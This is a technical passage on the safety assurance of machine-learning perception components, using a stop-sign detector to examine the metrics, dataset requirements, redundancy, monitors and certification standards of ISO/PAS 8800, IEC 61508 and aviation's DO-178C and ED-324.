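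A better requirement would be measured per sign. For example, the AI might have to detect all but a stated fraction of signs, in enough frames, before the car reaches its stopping distance. Verifying this would take much more test data, because each sign would count only once, however many frames the camera took of it.

False detections raise the same issue. At 30 frames a second, an error rate of 1 percent per frame produces 18 false stop signs a minute. No car could brake for all of them, so the software has to filter them. If it acts only after three successive detections, and the errors are independent, the chance that any given three frames in a row are all wrong is one in a million, or about one false stop every nine hours. But a red advertising board that looks like a stop sign in one frame will probably look like one in the next, and the filter will let it through. The 1 percent limit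 is therefore meaningful only if the requirement also specifies the filter and how long false detections last.

### One metric for three requirements

Engineers cannot train or select a network directly on missed signs per 1,000 miles, so Hawkins converts the three requirements into two for the model. The performance requirement is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in detecting stop signs. The robustness requirement is that the model must maintain this score across a list of environmental features.

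Mean average precision builds on three simpler measures:

- **Intersection over union** compares the box that the network draws with the correct box. It is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. The team chooses a minimum, often 0.5, for a detection to count as correct.
- **Precision** is the share of reported signs that are correct.
- **Recall** is the share of real signs that the network finds.

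The network gives each detection a confidence score, and the team chooses a cut-off below which the software ignores it. Lowering the cut-off finds more signs but usually lets in more false ones. If the team plots precision against recall for every possible cut-off, the area under the curve is the average precision. In symbols, with *p*(*r*) as the precision at recall *r*:

AP = ∫₀¹ *p*(*r*) d*r*

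The mean average precision is the mean of this figure over the object classes, and in some versions also over several minimum overlaps. Hawkins's requirement concerns one class, stop signs, and is incomplete because it sets no minimum overlap. The same network might score 0.95 with a minimum of 0.5 and much less with a minimum of 0.9.

Hawkins presents the metric as a combined measure of the three safety requirements. A hypothetical test can show whether it can guarantee all three. The test has 1,000 frames that each contain one stop sign, 1,000 frames that contain none, and a minimum overlap of 0.5.

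| Network | Average precision | Requirement it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Finds 900 of the 1,000 signs and reports no false ones | 0.90 | Detection: 90% of frames instead of 95% |
| Finds every sign, but also reports one in 111 of the empty frames, with false and true detections mixed evenly at every confidence score | 0.90 | False detection: 11% of empty frames instead of less than 1% |
| Finds every sign and reports no false ones, but draws each box 5% too narrow and 5% too short | 1.00 | Location: about 4 metres out at a distance of 80 metres, if the car judges distance by the sign's apparent size |

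All three networks pass at 0.90, but each fails a safety requirement. One averaged metric can't guarantee that a network meets three separate limits, because a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. Hawkins writes that the limit should represent an "acceptable trade-off" between the measures, but the safety requirements don't allow one, so a network may not miss one frame in ten even if it never reports a false sign.

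Raising the limit to 0.95 would solve only part of the problem. Average precision can't exceed the network's highest recall, so the network would have to find at least 95 percent of signs at some cut-off. But the car uses only one cut-off, and the network might reach that recall only at the lowest one, where false detections are most common.

Precision also depends on the share of images that contain a stop sign. Suppose a network finds every sign but also reports a sign in 1 percent of the frames that have none. On the test set above, its precision is 99 percent. On a road where only one frame in 100 contains a stop sign, about half of its reports would be false.

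Hawkins does recognise that the 0.90 needs a justification. For the location requirement, he proposes to calculate distances from the video images and show that a box with too little overlap also breaks the distance limit. But safety requires the converse, that every box with enough overlap is also within 1.2 metres. His check would show only that the overlap limit isn't needlessly strict. If the car judges distance by apparent size, keeping every box within 1.2 metres takes an overlap of about 0.97 when the sign is 80 metres away. At that distance, a box with an overlap of just 0.5 could put the sign 33 metres too far away. A map or a second sensor would reduce the error, but the justification would then have to include it.

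The simplest remedy is to keep three limits on the model, one for each safety requirement, and test the model against them at the cut-off the car will use. Mean average precision would still be useful for comparing candidate networks during training.

The robustness requirement covers six features:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
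| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Obscured part of the sign | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

These levels give 1,728 combinations, and the requirement doesn't specify whether the network must reach 0.90 in every combination, at every level of each feature, or only on average. Requiring only an average would be dangerous, because if heavy fog appears in 2 percent of the test images, a network could score 0.30 on those and 0.95 on the rest and still average 0.94. "High" rain also needs to be defined in millimetres per hour so that people can agree on whether an image shows it.

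The list also doesn't cover every case. A hedge may cover 70 percent of a sign, more than the 50 percent in the table, but the car still has to stop there. Under clause 9, the team would have to extend the requirement or report the gap so that vehicle-level engineers can handle such signs another way.

### Breaking down the vehicle-level target

Hawkins doesn't show a calculation that leads from misses per 1,000 miles to 95 percent of frames, or from there to 0.90. Abbaspour and colleagues derive nine requirements with numerical limits for software that decides whether the car is on a permitted road, but they don't explain where the limits come from either. Two of the requirements conflict. The software must classify the road correctly at least 99 percent of the time, and it must make no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, the minimum rate they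 set for its confidence score, the software would make 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and a 1 percent error rate would allow 1,800 mistakes.

They then compare the result with an example target of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so the target is met only if at most one mistake in 1,000 leads to an undesired event. They propose measuring the risk in testing and tightening the limits until the risk is low enough, for example by raising a confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. This could work, but the team would learn only late in the project whether its requirements were roughly right.

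Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, regard this as a general fault in the standards. They object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break the vehicle-level criterion down into error rates for the AI component. But ISO 21448 is vague about how to do this, and ISO 26262 was not designed for components that will always make some errors. An integrity level can't fill the gap either, because ISO/PAS 8800 recommends the same methods at every level.

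The objection applies mainly to cars whose drivers may look away from the road. If a driver is supervising, a lane-keeping system that fails once in 1,000 hours might be acceptable, and the maker can demonstrate that rate by test driving. The acceptable failure rate is far lower when no driver is supervising. ISO left risk analysis to the other vehicle standards, which doesn't help a team that can't find the method in them.

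Werling and colleagues propose the method behind BMW's first system of this kind, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They start with injuries to people and work down. For hazards that arise in brief encounters, the calculation is:

injuries per hour = encounters per hour × chance that the car reacts wrongly × chance of a collision × chance of an injury

The figures in their examples are illustrative. Human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, and the automated car must beat that rate by a safety margin. The team divides the permitted risk among hazard scenarios. In one, a stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane. The car encounters this once every 50 hours, a collision is certain if it doesn't react, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the scenario is allowed to contribute at most one death per billion hours, the car can fail to react in at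 most one of every 2 million encounters.

No team could stage 2 million encounters to test this, so Werling and colleagues split the task among a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner). The car brakes if at least two of the three detect the obstacle. In a trial of 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss it zero, one and two times. Allowing for the small sample and assuming independent misses, the chance that at least two sensors miss the same obstacle is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Supporting the same figure by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure. The figure is still about 20 times too high for this scenario, but more testing could feasibly bring it down to the required level.

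The result depends on the independence assumption as much here as it did for the ten frames. Radar and lidar can both have trouble telling a stationary object from its background. If both missed the same obstacle in one encounter in 10,000, the combination would fail ten times as often. Werling and colleagues therefore model shared causes explicitly and simulate large numbers of encounters. They also record the distance at which each sensor detects the obstacle, because a simple pass or fail would treat a slightly late detection as a total miss. In their example, the first simulation gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, seven times the limit for all scenarios together. The remedy is to limit how much faster the car drives than the traffic in the next lane, rather than to change the sensors.

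This answers the objection, but not every company could use the approach, because it requires data from a large fleet to estimate how often each scenario occurs, and staged trials for the rare ones. Motorway traffic jams are also a much simpler setting than city streets, and Werling and colleagues say that even there, no one can claim that a method finds every hazardous scenario.

For stop signs, the method would at least make the missing steps explicit. Suppose the team allots a sixth of the 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to missed stop signs. Suppose also that the car meets five signs an hour, one missed sign in 100 leads to a collision, and one collision in ten causes a severe or fatal injury. The car may then miss at most one sign in 200,000, the figure assumed earlier. If a digital map independently supplies all but one sign in 1,000, the camera may miss at most one in 200. That requirement is demanding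 but believable for a network, and the figure of 95 percent of frames doesn't guarantee that the network meets it.

The team would still have to look for signs that the map and the camera both miss. A stop sign that a road crew put up this morning isn't on the map, and if a worker is holding it, the network's training data may include nothing like it. If one sign in 10,000 is like this and the camera misses half of them, the car drives through one sign in 20,000 for this reason alone, which is ten times the limit.

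## Specifying and checking the data

Nobody can write out the rule that a stop-sign detector should follow, so the labels on its training images have to define behaviour that a specification would normally define. If annotators mark a stop sign lying in the back of a lorry as a stop sign, the car may learn to brake behind lorries that carry one.

According to Ullrich and colleagues, a network's architecture and training data contain assumptions about the system, and its test data contain assumptions about where people may use it. These assumptions are harder to review than written ones. A careful reader can notice that a specification never mentions fog, but someone scrolling through 50,000 images is unlikely to notice that hardly any show a sign in fog at dusk. The data therefore need their own written requirements.

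### Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800

Clause 11 requires a team to define an iterative life cycle for its datasets, so that the data can change when the safety requirements change or when cars on the road reveal gaps. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the life cycle that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends, a V-model with six stages. The examples in the table are invented.

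| Stage | What the team does | Example for hand-held stop signs |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | States what the data must contain | At least 2,000 images, a third of them at night |
| Design | Decides where the data will come from and what to record about each image | Film at 50 roadworks and note the weather and distance |
| Implementation | Collects or generates the images and labels them | Annotators draw a box around each sign |
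| Verification | Checks the dataset against its requirements | Count the night images and inspect a sample of boxes |
| Validation | Checks that the dataset suits its intended use | See whether a network trained on it finds signs at new roadworks |
| Maintenance | Updates the data during operation | Add a new folding sign that crews have started to use |

The team must also identify which properties of the data matter for safety. ISO/PAS 8800 lists nine: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Completeness, for example, means the data and the records that accompany them cover the input space, the safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances to the images. Independence means information doesn't leak from one dataset to another.

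Next, a safety analysis examines how the data could fall short, why that might happen, and whether the shortfall could break an AI safety requirement. Engineers can use methods they already know from other hazardous systems. In a hazard and operability study, they apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the dataset, which might lead them to ask what happens if the dataset has no night images. In a fault tree, they start from a missed sign and work back to possible causes in the data.

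Suppose the analysis finds that annotators skip signs more than 60 metres away because they look too small. The network would then learn to treat distant stop signs as background, which would break the requirement to detect them from 80 metres. The team has to write a dataset requirement that prevents or mitigates this, perhaps that a quarter of the labelled signs must be between 60 and 80 metres away. It also has to trace the dataset requirement to the AI safety requirement. If someone later extends the detection distance to 150 metres for faster roads, the team can use the trace to find which data are inadequate.

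The work products are the life cycle, the evidence from each of its phases, the safety analyses and the dataset requirements specification. Clause 11's requirements set no minimum number of images and no maximum rate of labelling errors, so the team has to choose and defend its own figures.

It is easy to choose figures that are simple to check but provide little evidence of safety. One sample requirement from Abbaspour and colleagues requires at least 10,000 fully annotated images. Their test would correctly reject a set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated, but it would accept 10,000 fully annotated images of the same street. Another requires annotated pedestrians who are at most 70 percent hidden. Its test rejects a pedestrian who is 70.1 percent hidden but would accept a dataset in which every pedestrian is in full view.

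### What ISO/IEC 5259 adds

The ISO/IEC 5259 series deals with data quality for machine learning in any sector. Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024) gives measures for 23 characteristics of data, including balance, diversity, relevance and representativeness. Part 3 (2024) sets requirements for managing data quality from the first idea for a dataset to its disposal, but it doesn't prescribe detailed methods or metrics. It defines a data quality claim as a statement of how far data satisfy a requirement.

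A car maker could use the series to define and report a figure such as "98 percent of stop signs have a correct box". Whether 98 percent is enough depends on the AI safety requirements, so the maker still has to do the analysis and tracing in clause 11.

Even computing the figure can be difficult. Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) found in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* that people rarely use the ISO measures because the standards don't specify how to implement them. Software can compute some directly, such as the share of images with a label. Others, such as the measure of whether samples are independent, need reference data or a choice of method. Representativeness, which the argument for a stop-sign detector relies on heavily, needs an expert's judgement and can't be automated.

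Jung and colleagues also tested some of the ISO measures by inserting errors into a table of hospital data. When they replaced half the values in the affected columns with other values from the same column, the score for syntactic accuracy, which measures whether each value is permitted, fell by only 0.004. The score on a measure that used a language model to judge whether each value was true fell by 0.567. A check for permitted sign labels would have the same weakness as syntactic accuracy, because it would accept the permitted label "stop sign" on a picture of a no-entry sign.

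### Five data requirements and how Hawkins checks them

Hawkins groups the data requirements for the detector under relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. The dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes of traffic sign, all from German roads, although the car is meant for the United Kingdom.

| Criterion | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images are sufficiently representative of those from the car's camera | The camera was a different one, but with comparable performance and the same resolution |
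| Relevance | All signs in the images are signs found on UK roads | The team looked for signs that don't apply in the UK and removed them |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Annotators had training, and the team inspected a random sample of boxes |
| Balance | Every UK road sign has an equal number of samples | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer speed-limit signs |
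| Completeness | The data represent each viable combination of the six environmental features | The team examined the distribution of features, found too little heavy rain and added synthetic images |

Removing German signs makes the remaining images meet the second requirement, but it adds no images of British roads. The dataset could pass without any examples of a sign used only in the UK. Stop signs look much the same in both countries, so the larger concern for them is the setting. In Britain they usually stand on the left of the road, and they may be partly hidden by kinds of hedge or street furniture that the German images don't show. A modest set of British images would let the team measure how much these differences matter.

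The accuracy requirement should also limit how much larger than the sign a box can be, because loose boxes can cause errors that exceed the 1.2-metre limit on location. A box that contains the whole sign may also contain a lot of wall. If the annotators consistently draw boxes 5 percent too large, the network will learn to do the same, and a car that judges distance by apparent size will place a sign 80 metres away about 4 metres too close.

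Random sampling is a reasonable check, but it needs a stated sample size and pass mark. If the team inspects 300 boxes and finds no mistakes, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent are wrong, which still allows about 520 wrong ones. In a balanced dataset, only about seven of the 300 would be stop signs, so the team should sample more heavily from the classes where a mistake is most dangerous.

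### More combinations than images

The completeness requirement is the hardest to meet. If each of the 43 sign classes has to appear in every one of the 1,728 combinations of the six features, there are 74,304 cells to fill. Even if no two of the 52,000 images fell in the same cell, 22,304 cells would be empty. Real images are far less evenly spread, since most show clean signs in ordinary weather.

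Restricting the requirement to stop signs wouldn't solve the problem, because a balanced dataset of this size has about 1,200 stop signs for 1,728 combinations. Hawkins reports a shortage of heavy-rain images, but a dataset with enough of them could still include none that show a damaged sign in the dark.

The word "viable" excludes combinations that can't occur, though Hawkins doesn't say which these are. If glare means sunlight, it can't occur in the dark, and excluding those cases reduces the 1,728 combinations to 1,296. Across 43 classes that is 55,728 cells, still more than the number of images. Excluding glare in heavy rain and heavy fog as well would leave 39,474 cells, but it would remove some real conditions, because the sun sometimes shines through heavy rain, and drivers find it very hard to see when it does. Each exclusion needs evidence that the combination can't occur, not just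 that it is rare.

The team has four main ways to deal with the cells that remain:

- **Cover pairs of features.** There are 183 pairs of levels, such as heavy fog with a damaged sign, or 7,869 across all classes. Each image covers 15 pairs at once, so this is feasible. But it could miss fog, darkness and an obscured sign occurring together, a combination that Hawkins adds to the verification data because experts consider it particularly challenging.
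- **Prioritise by hazard.** The team can collect more images where a miss is likely or would do most harm. Thirty images for every combination of stop-sign conditions would take 51,840, almost the size of the whole dataset, so even here it has to be selective.
- **Narrow the input space.** Excluding heavy rain and heavy fog leaves 972 combinations. The car then has to recognise those conditions and respond safely, and the vehicle-level engineers have to agree to the restriction.
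- **Synthesise the missing images.** This fills cells quickly, but the images may not resemble what the camera would see.

Most teams will probably need to cover all pairs of features, as a sensible minimum, and add images for dangerous combinations of three or more. The requirement should state which combinations the team has chosen to cover, because 52,000 images can't cover "each viable combination".

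### Synthetic images as safety evidence

Hawkins uses simple mathematical models to add fog, and generative AI to add glare and rain. The team inspects a random sample of the AI-generated images to check that they are relevant and accurate. Simulators can produce an entire scene, including accidents that would be unsafe to stage, and they supply exact labels.

Human inspection is a weak test of realism. A reviewer may accept an image because the rain looks convincing, while the network relies on a faint pattern left by the image generator. Real rain also puts drops on the lens and changes the camera's exposure, and streaks added to an image may not reproduce these effects. Adding rain in 20 different ways to 50 photographs of signs produces 1,000 images of the same 50 signs.

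The danger is greater if the team makes its test images in the same way as its training images. The network may have learned to handle the generator's rain, so a high score is little evidence that it can handle real rain. Ullrich and colleagues warn that inaccuracies in simulation can undermine its credibility, and conclude that validation has to return to the real world. Abbaspour and colleagues propose adding synthetic scenes with dangerous shadows to the test data as objective evidence that the system meets its safety requirements in extreme conditions. That claim seems too strong unless someone has shown that performance in synthetic shadows predicts performance in real ones.

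A team can check this by keeping its few real heavy-rain images out of training and testing the network on them. If the network finds 97 percent of signs in synthetic rain but only 80 percent in real rain, the synthetic result can't support a claim about how it performs on the road. The synthetic images may still be useful for training if they raise the 80 percent figure. They are also good for exposing weaknesses, since a missed sign in synthetic fog gives engineers a specific condition to look for in real fog.

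### Balanced data and operational data

Training data don't have to contain each kind of sign in the same proportion as real roads do. If hand-held signs make up one in 1,000 signs in the training data, a network can miss every one and still classify 99.9 percent of signs correctly. Adding more examples of hand-held signs makes those misses count for more during training. It can also make the network report rare signs too often, so the team should set the confidence cut-off using data with realistic proportions.

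An estimate of how often the car will fail has to reflect how often it meets each condition:

miss rate on the road = sum over all conditions of (share of signs met in that condition × miss rate in that condition)

Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of signs in clear weather and 20 percent in heavy fog. A test set with equal numbers of each gives a miss rate of 10.5 percent, but if only one sign in 100 on the road is in heavy fog, the true rate is about 1.2 percent. Balanced data can also understate the miss rate. If a detector misses 0.5 percent of signs by day and 3 percent at night, a balanced test gives 1.75 percent, but on a lorry that meets 90 percent of its signs at night, the detector will miss 2.75 percent.

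Hawkins adds extra images of extreme conditions and difficult combinations to the verification data, arguing that it should not be balanced like development data. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the raw score on such a set doesn't measure how often the system will fail on the road. The team has to report the results for each condition separately, then weight them by how often the car will meet that condition.

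### Common failures in the data

| Failure | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Label errors | Annotators mark 300 no-entry signs as stop signs | Two annotators disagree about the same image, or a trained network confidently contradicts the label |
| Leakage between datasets | Frames of the same sign are in both the training and test data | Searches find near-identical images, and the score drops on new roads |
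| Unrealistic synthetic images | Rain streaks appear without drops on the lens | The network does much better in synthetic rain than in real rain |

An ordinary test score can hide all of these problems. If the same annotators made the same mistake in the training and test data, a network that repeats the mistake is marked correct. A second group of annotators, working from the written definition of a stop sign without seeing the existing labels, is more likely to find the error.

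Leakage is especially likely with video. Hawkins sets aside 20 percent of the images in each class for internal testing but doesn't explain how the team picks them. If the camera took 30 frames of each sign and the team chose images at random, a typical sign would have about 24 frames in the training data and six in the test data. The test would then largely measure whether the network recognises signs it has already seen.

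Researchers found a similar problem in nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving datasets whose training and test data often cover the same places. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, systems that draw maps from sensor data performed significantly worse when the researchers separated the data by location. Some earlier conclusions about which designs worked best also proved unreliable.

Software can search for leakage by computing a short code for each image, with similar images getting similar codes, and comparing the codes across datasets. This finds neighbouring video frames, but it may not match a sign seen from 80 metres with the same sign seen from 20. It is safer to record the location of every sign during collection and keep all images from one place in the same dataset.

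## Designing and training the component

Even a network trained on well-checked data will miss some stop signs, so the team has to plan for mistakes as well as try to reduce them. Clause 10 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers choosing and training the network, and the parts around it that should keep the car safe when the network is wrong.

### Clause 10 of ISO/PAS 8800

According to Hawkins, clause 10 requires the team to:

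- justify its choice of AI technology by showing that the technology can meet the AI safety requirements
- allocate those requirements to components
- define enough architectural and development measures to meet the requirements and to reduce the risk from the errors that remain
- argue that the combination of measures is effective
- analyse the system's outputs, and its parts where that is reasonably practicable, for ways to break the vehicle-level requirements
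- identify how the development computers differ from the car's computer, and evaluate what the differences could do to safety.

For the first item, Hawkins chooses YOLO ("you only look once"), a type of detector that has already worked in automated driving. That record makes the choice plausible, but a short calculation can test it against the requirement. A stop sign 75 cm wide and 80 metres away covers about 16 pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view. If the software shrinks the image to 640 pixels before passing it to the network, the sign is about five pixels wide, and better training is unlikely to make up for the lost detail.

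Allocation matters because the car's software can drop a sign after the network has detected it. In Hawkins's design, detections go into a database of tracked objects, which has limited room, so software merges or discards some entries. If the team assigns "detect stop signs" only to the network, nobody has to make sure that the database keeps the detected signs.

Architectural measures change the parts of the system, for example by adding a second camera, while development measures change how the team makes the network, for example by training it on more damaged signs. ISO includes examples of both in clause 10, but the team decides which are sufficient, so its argument has to explain which errors each measure reduces and by how much. For example, a second camera of the same kind might capture a sign that a lamppost hides from the first, but it would help little in fog.

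### The three stages of realisation

TR 5469 offers a way to organise this work when a team cannot show directly that its AI complies with an existing functional safety standard. It divides the making of an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from human expertise, and processing inputs to generate outputs. At each stage the team selects the properties it needs and derives acceptance criteria for them. According to ISO/IEC, the properties come from existing standards such as IEC 61508, but which ones the team selects depends on the application.

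| Stage | Possible property for the stop-sign detector | Possible acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | The images cover hand-held signs | At least 2,000 images, a third of them at night |
| Knowledge induction | The trained network tolerates partly hidden signs | It finds at least 95% of signs that are half covered |
| Output generation | The car's computer responds in time | It processes every frame within 33 milliseconds |

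The criteria in this table are invented. Dividing them into three stages helps engineers trace a failure, since a missed hand-held sign could come from missing images, poor training or a late result. But passing all three stages doesn't guarantee a safe car, because the reasoning that connects each criterion to the hazard could be flawed.

### Monitors, redundancy and limits

Engineers have four main ways to protect the car from the network's remaining errors.

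| Architecture | Failure it covers | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional monitor with a safe state | The output breaks a rule that engineers can write down, as when a nearby sign vanishes between frames | The output is wrong but breaks no rule |
| Diverse redundant channels | One channel misses a sign that another finds | All channels miss the sign for the same reason |
| Out-of-distribution detection | The image is unlike the training data, as in a sandstorm | The network makes a mistake on an ordinary-looking image |
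| Limits on outputs | The system commands something extreme, such as full braking for a doubtful sign | The command is wrong but within the limits, as when the car carries on past a sign |

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor on a simulated car with a pedestrian detector. They required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames. In 100 difficult scenarios, the network failed 31 times without an error message, and the monitor caught 29 of them. In one case, glare blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds and a pedestrian disappeared from the output for 12 frames. The monitor flagged this because the pedestrian had been close by and had not left the area.

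In the two failures that the monitor missed, the network had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered this. Yang and Wang propose a rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". Engineers could check this in a simulator, which records what every object is, but a monitor on the road would first have to recognise the pedestrian on its own. The score of 29 out of 31 also overstates the monitor's performance, because the experiment mostly defined failure by the same rule that the monitor checked.

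False alarms limit how strict a monitor can be. Yang and Wang report none in 100 ordinary scenarios and calculate with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at most 3.6 percent. If each scenario lasted a minute, that rate would still allow about two false alarms an hour. The safe state therefore has to be safe even when the alarm is false. An emergency stop on a fast road could cause a rear-end collision, so slowing down or switching to a simpler backup may be better.

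Cameras make independent monitoring harder because, as *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* points out, a conventional controller may not handle images reliably. The paper's design combines AI channels, a voting component, an independent monitor and human operators in a control room. Operators may have time to question a prediction about hydrogen, but a car at 40 mph covers the last 80 metres before a stop sign in about 4.5 seconds.

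### Two channels with a common weakness

Suppose a car has two networks that each miss one sign in 100, and that it brakes if either finds a sign. If their misses are independent, both miss only one sign in 10,000. Engineers who calculate hardware reliability allow for shared causes with a beta factor, the share of each channel's failures that also affect the other. With *p* as the miss rate of one network and β as the beta factor:

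chance that both miss = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both networks miss | Improvement over one network |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 sign in 10,000 | 100 times |
| 1% | 1 sign in 5,050 | 50 times |
| 10% | 1 sign in 925 | 9 times |
| 50% | 1 sign in 199 | 2 times |

If just one miss in ten has a cause common to both networks, more than 90 percent of the improvement is lost. Adding a third network with the same weakness would hardly help, since all three would still miss about one sign in 1,000. Two networks trained on the same 52,000 German images are likely to share weaknesses, even if their designs differ. A channel that uses a map or another type of sensor is less likely to fail at the same time as a network.

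Redundancy can also increase false detections. If each network independently reports a non-existent sign in 1 percent of frames, a car that acts on either network's report gets a false one in about 2 percent of frames. Requiring both networks to agree would nearly eliminate these false detections, but the car would then miss about 2 percent of signs, instead of the 1 percent a single network would miss.

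Out-of-distribution detection, which measures how unlike the training data an image is, can produce mostly false alarms because unusual images are rare. Suppose a detector flags 95 percent of unusual signs but also 5 percent of ordinary ones, and one sign in 1,000 is unusual. Among a million signs, it would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 49,950, or about 53 false alarms for each real one. It might be acceptable for a vehicle to slow down slightly at every alarm, but not to stop at every one.

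### Traceability and coverage in aviation software

Aviation is the clearest example of how learned behaviour changes the development process. DO-178C, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C, is the main standard for aircraft software, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it. The rigour it requires depends on the software's design assurance level, which ranges from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety.

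At the higher levels, engineers refine system requirements into high-level and then low-level software requirements, and trace each low-level requirement to the code that implements it. They must also be able to trace the code back to the requirements, which exposes code that no requirement calls for. They base their tests on the requirements, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure the tests exercised. Level C requires the tests to run every statement. Level B also requires them to produce every outcome of every decision, and level A further requires them to show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome.

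Coverage is a useful check on ordinary code. If engineers test the blade machine only with its cover closed, the line that turns off the motor never runs. That gap in coverage means that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the line serves no purpose.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can achieve 100 percent coverage of a neural network's code, because the code repeats the same few operations millions of times for every image. Replacing all the trained weights with random numbers would make the network useless, but the same test would still cover all the code.

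A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which structural coverage treats as data. Even a small network of 1,000 units, each either active or inactive, has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ activity patterns. One image produces one of these patterns, and full structural coverage provides no information about the others.

### Data, models and implementation in ED-324/ARP6983

ED-324/ARP6983, still a draft in October 2026, adds a layer for machine learning between the aircraft system and its ordinary software and hardware. This layer covers the "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. DO-178C still applies to the software that implements the constituent. The process is W-shaped, with one V for creating and checking the trained model and another for putting it on the aircraft.

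| Activity | Ordinary software under DO-178C | Learned component under the ED-324/ARP6983 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Defining behaviour | Engineers write detailed software requirements | Engineers write requirements for the constituent, then set quality criteria for the data and organise the data for training, validation and testing |
| Design | Engineers write code that traces to the requirements | Engineers build, train and optimise a model, then verify it against its requirements |
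| Implementation | Engineers integrate the code and test it on the target computer | Engineers describe the trained model exactly, implement that description and check that performance is preserved |

In the process described in *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions (2024)*, engineers derive the component's operating conditions from those of the whole system, then use them to develop the dataset. For example, if an aircraft has to find people at sea in winter, an auditor can trace that condition to the winter images and the test results, although no one can trace it to a particular weight in the model.

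SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, limits the standard's first issue to supervised learning from labelled examples, with a model that doesn't change after training. Teams can use the first issue for aircraft functions only up to level C, so it can't be used for a network whose failure could directly cause a crash. It also leaves out information security and human factors. A second issue should cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's project page, gives June 2027 as the target for a study of what reinforcement learning would require.

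Bezzecchi and colleagues report a more basic concern from the FAA, that the draft concentrates on the development process rather than on evaluating the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for characteristics of the model itself, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small input changes, and then show that the deployed system meets them. This seems reasonable, since a disciplined process is weaker evidence for a trained model than for code that engineers can read.

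### From the training computer to the target

Engineers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a smaller one, which can change its results. Both ED-324/ARP6983 and clause 10 address this problem. For example, different software may order a network's additions differently, so the same weights can produce slightly different outputs. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the format cannot hold the extra 1 in so large a number, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

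Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, describe four levels of detail for specifying a trained model:

1. The mathematical operations.
2. The number formats, such as 32-bit or 8-bit, and what happens when a result is too large for them.
3. The exact order of the operations.
4. How the target computer carries out each operation.

Specifying more detail brings the two computers closer together but costs more work. Valot and colleagues therefore allow a difference as long as the model on the target still meets its limits. For the largest error on the test data, the rule is:

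largest error on target ≤ largest error after training + largest difference between the two models

Suppose the limit for locating a stop sign is 1.2 metres, and the trained network's largest error in testing is 1.1 metres. The target implementation's output may then differ from the trained network's by at most 0.1 metres. Valot and colleagues found that models in industrial use cases could keep the required properties at lower numerical precision.

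Their formula for mean squared error should be used more cautiously, because it calculates the margin from the average signed error, in which positive and negative errors cancel out. If a network's two errors are +1 and −1 metre, the average is zero, and the formula allows for an increase of only 0.01 when the computers' outputs differ by 0.1 metres. But if both errors grow in size by 0.1 metres, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.21.

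Small differences in confidence scores can also make the network miss signs that score near the cut-off. Suppose the stop-sign network finds signs in 95.4 percent of frames with a confidence cut-off of 0.50, and the car's computer changes scores by up to 0.01. If 0.6 percent of frames contain a correct detection that scores between 0.50 and 0.51, the car might lose all of those detections and find signs in only 94.8 percent of frames, below the required 95 percent. The team has measured these differences only on the test images, so it needs a separate reason to expect them to be equally small on the road.

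### AI in IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has very little on AI. Its table of software architecture techniques includes "artificial intelligence – fault correction", with no recommendation for or against it at safety integrity level 1 and "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4. A team can still use the technique at those higher levels if it explains its reasons and seeks the assessor's agreement.

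Taken literally, the entry is about software that uses AI to respond to faults, so it doesn't directly address a network that detects people or stop signs. Lundteigen takes the stricter view that the edition doesn't permit AI at all. That view makes more sense given the standard's other software requirements, which a deep network can't meet in the usual way.

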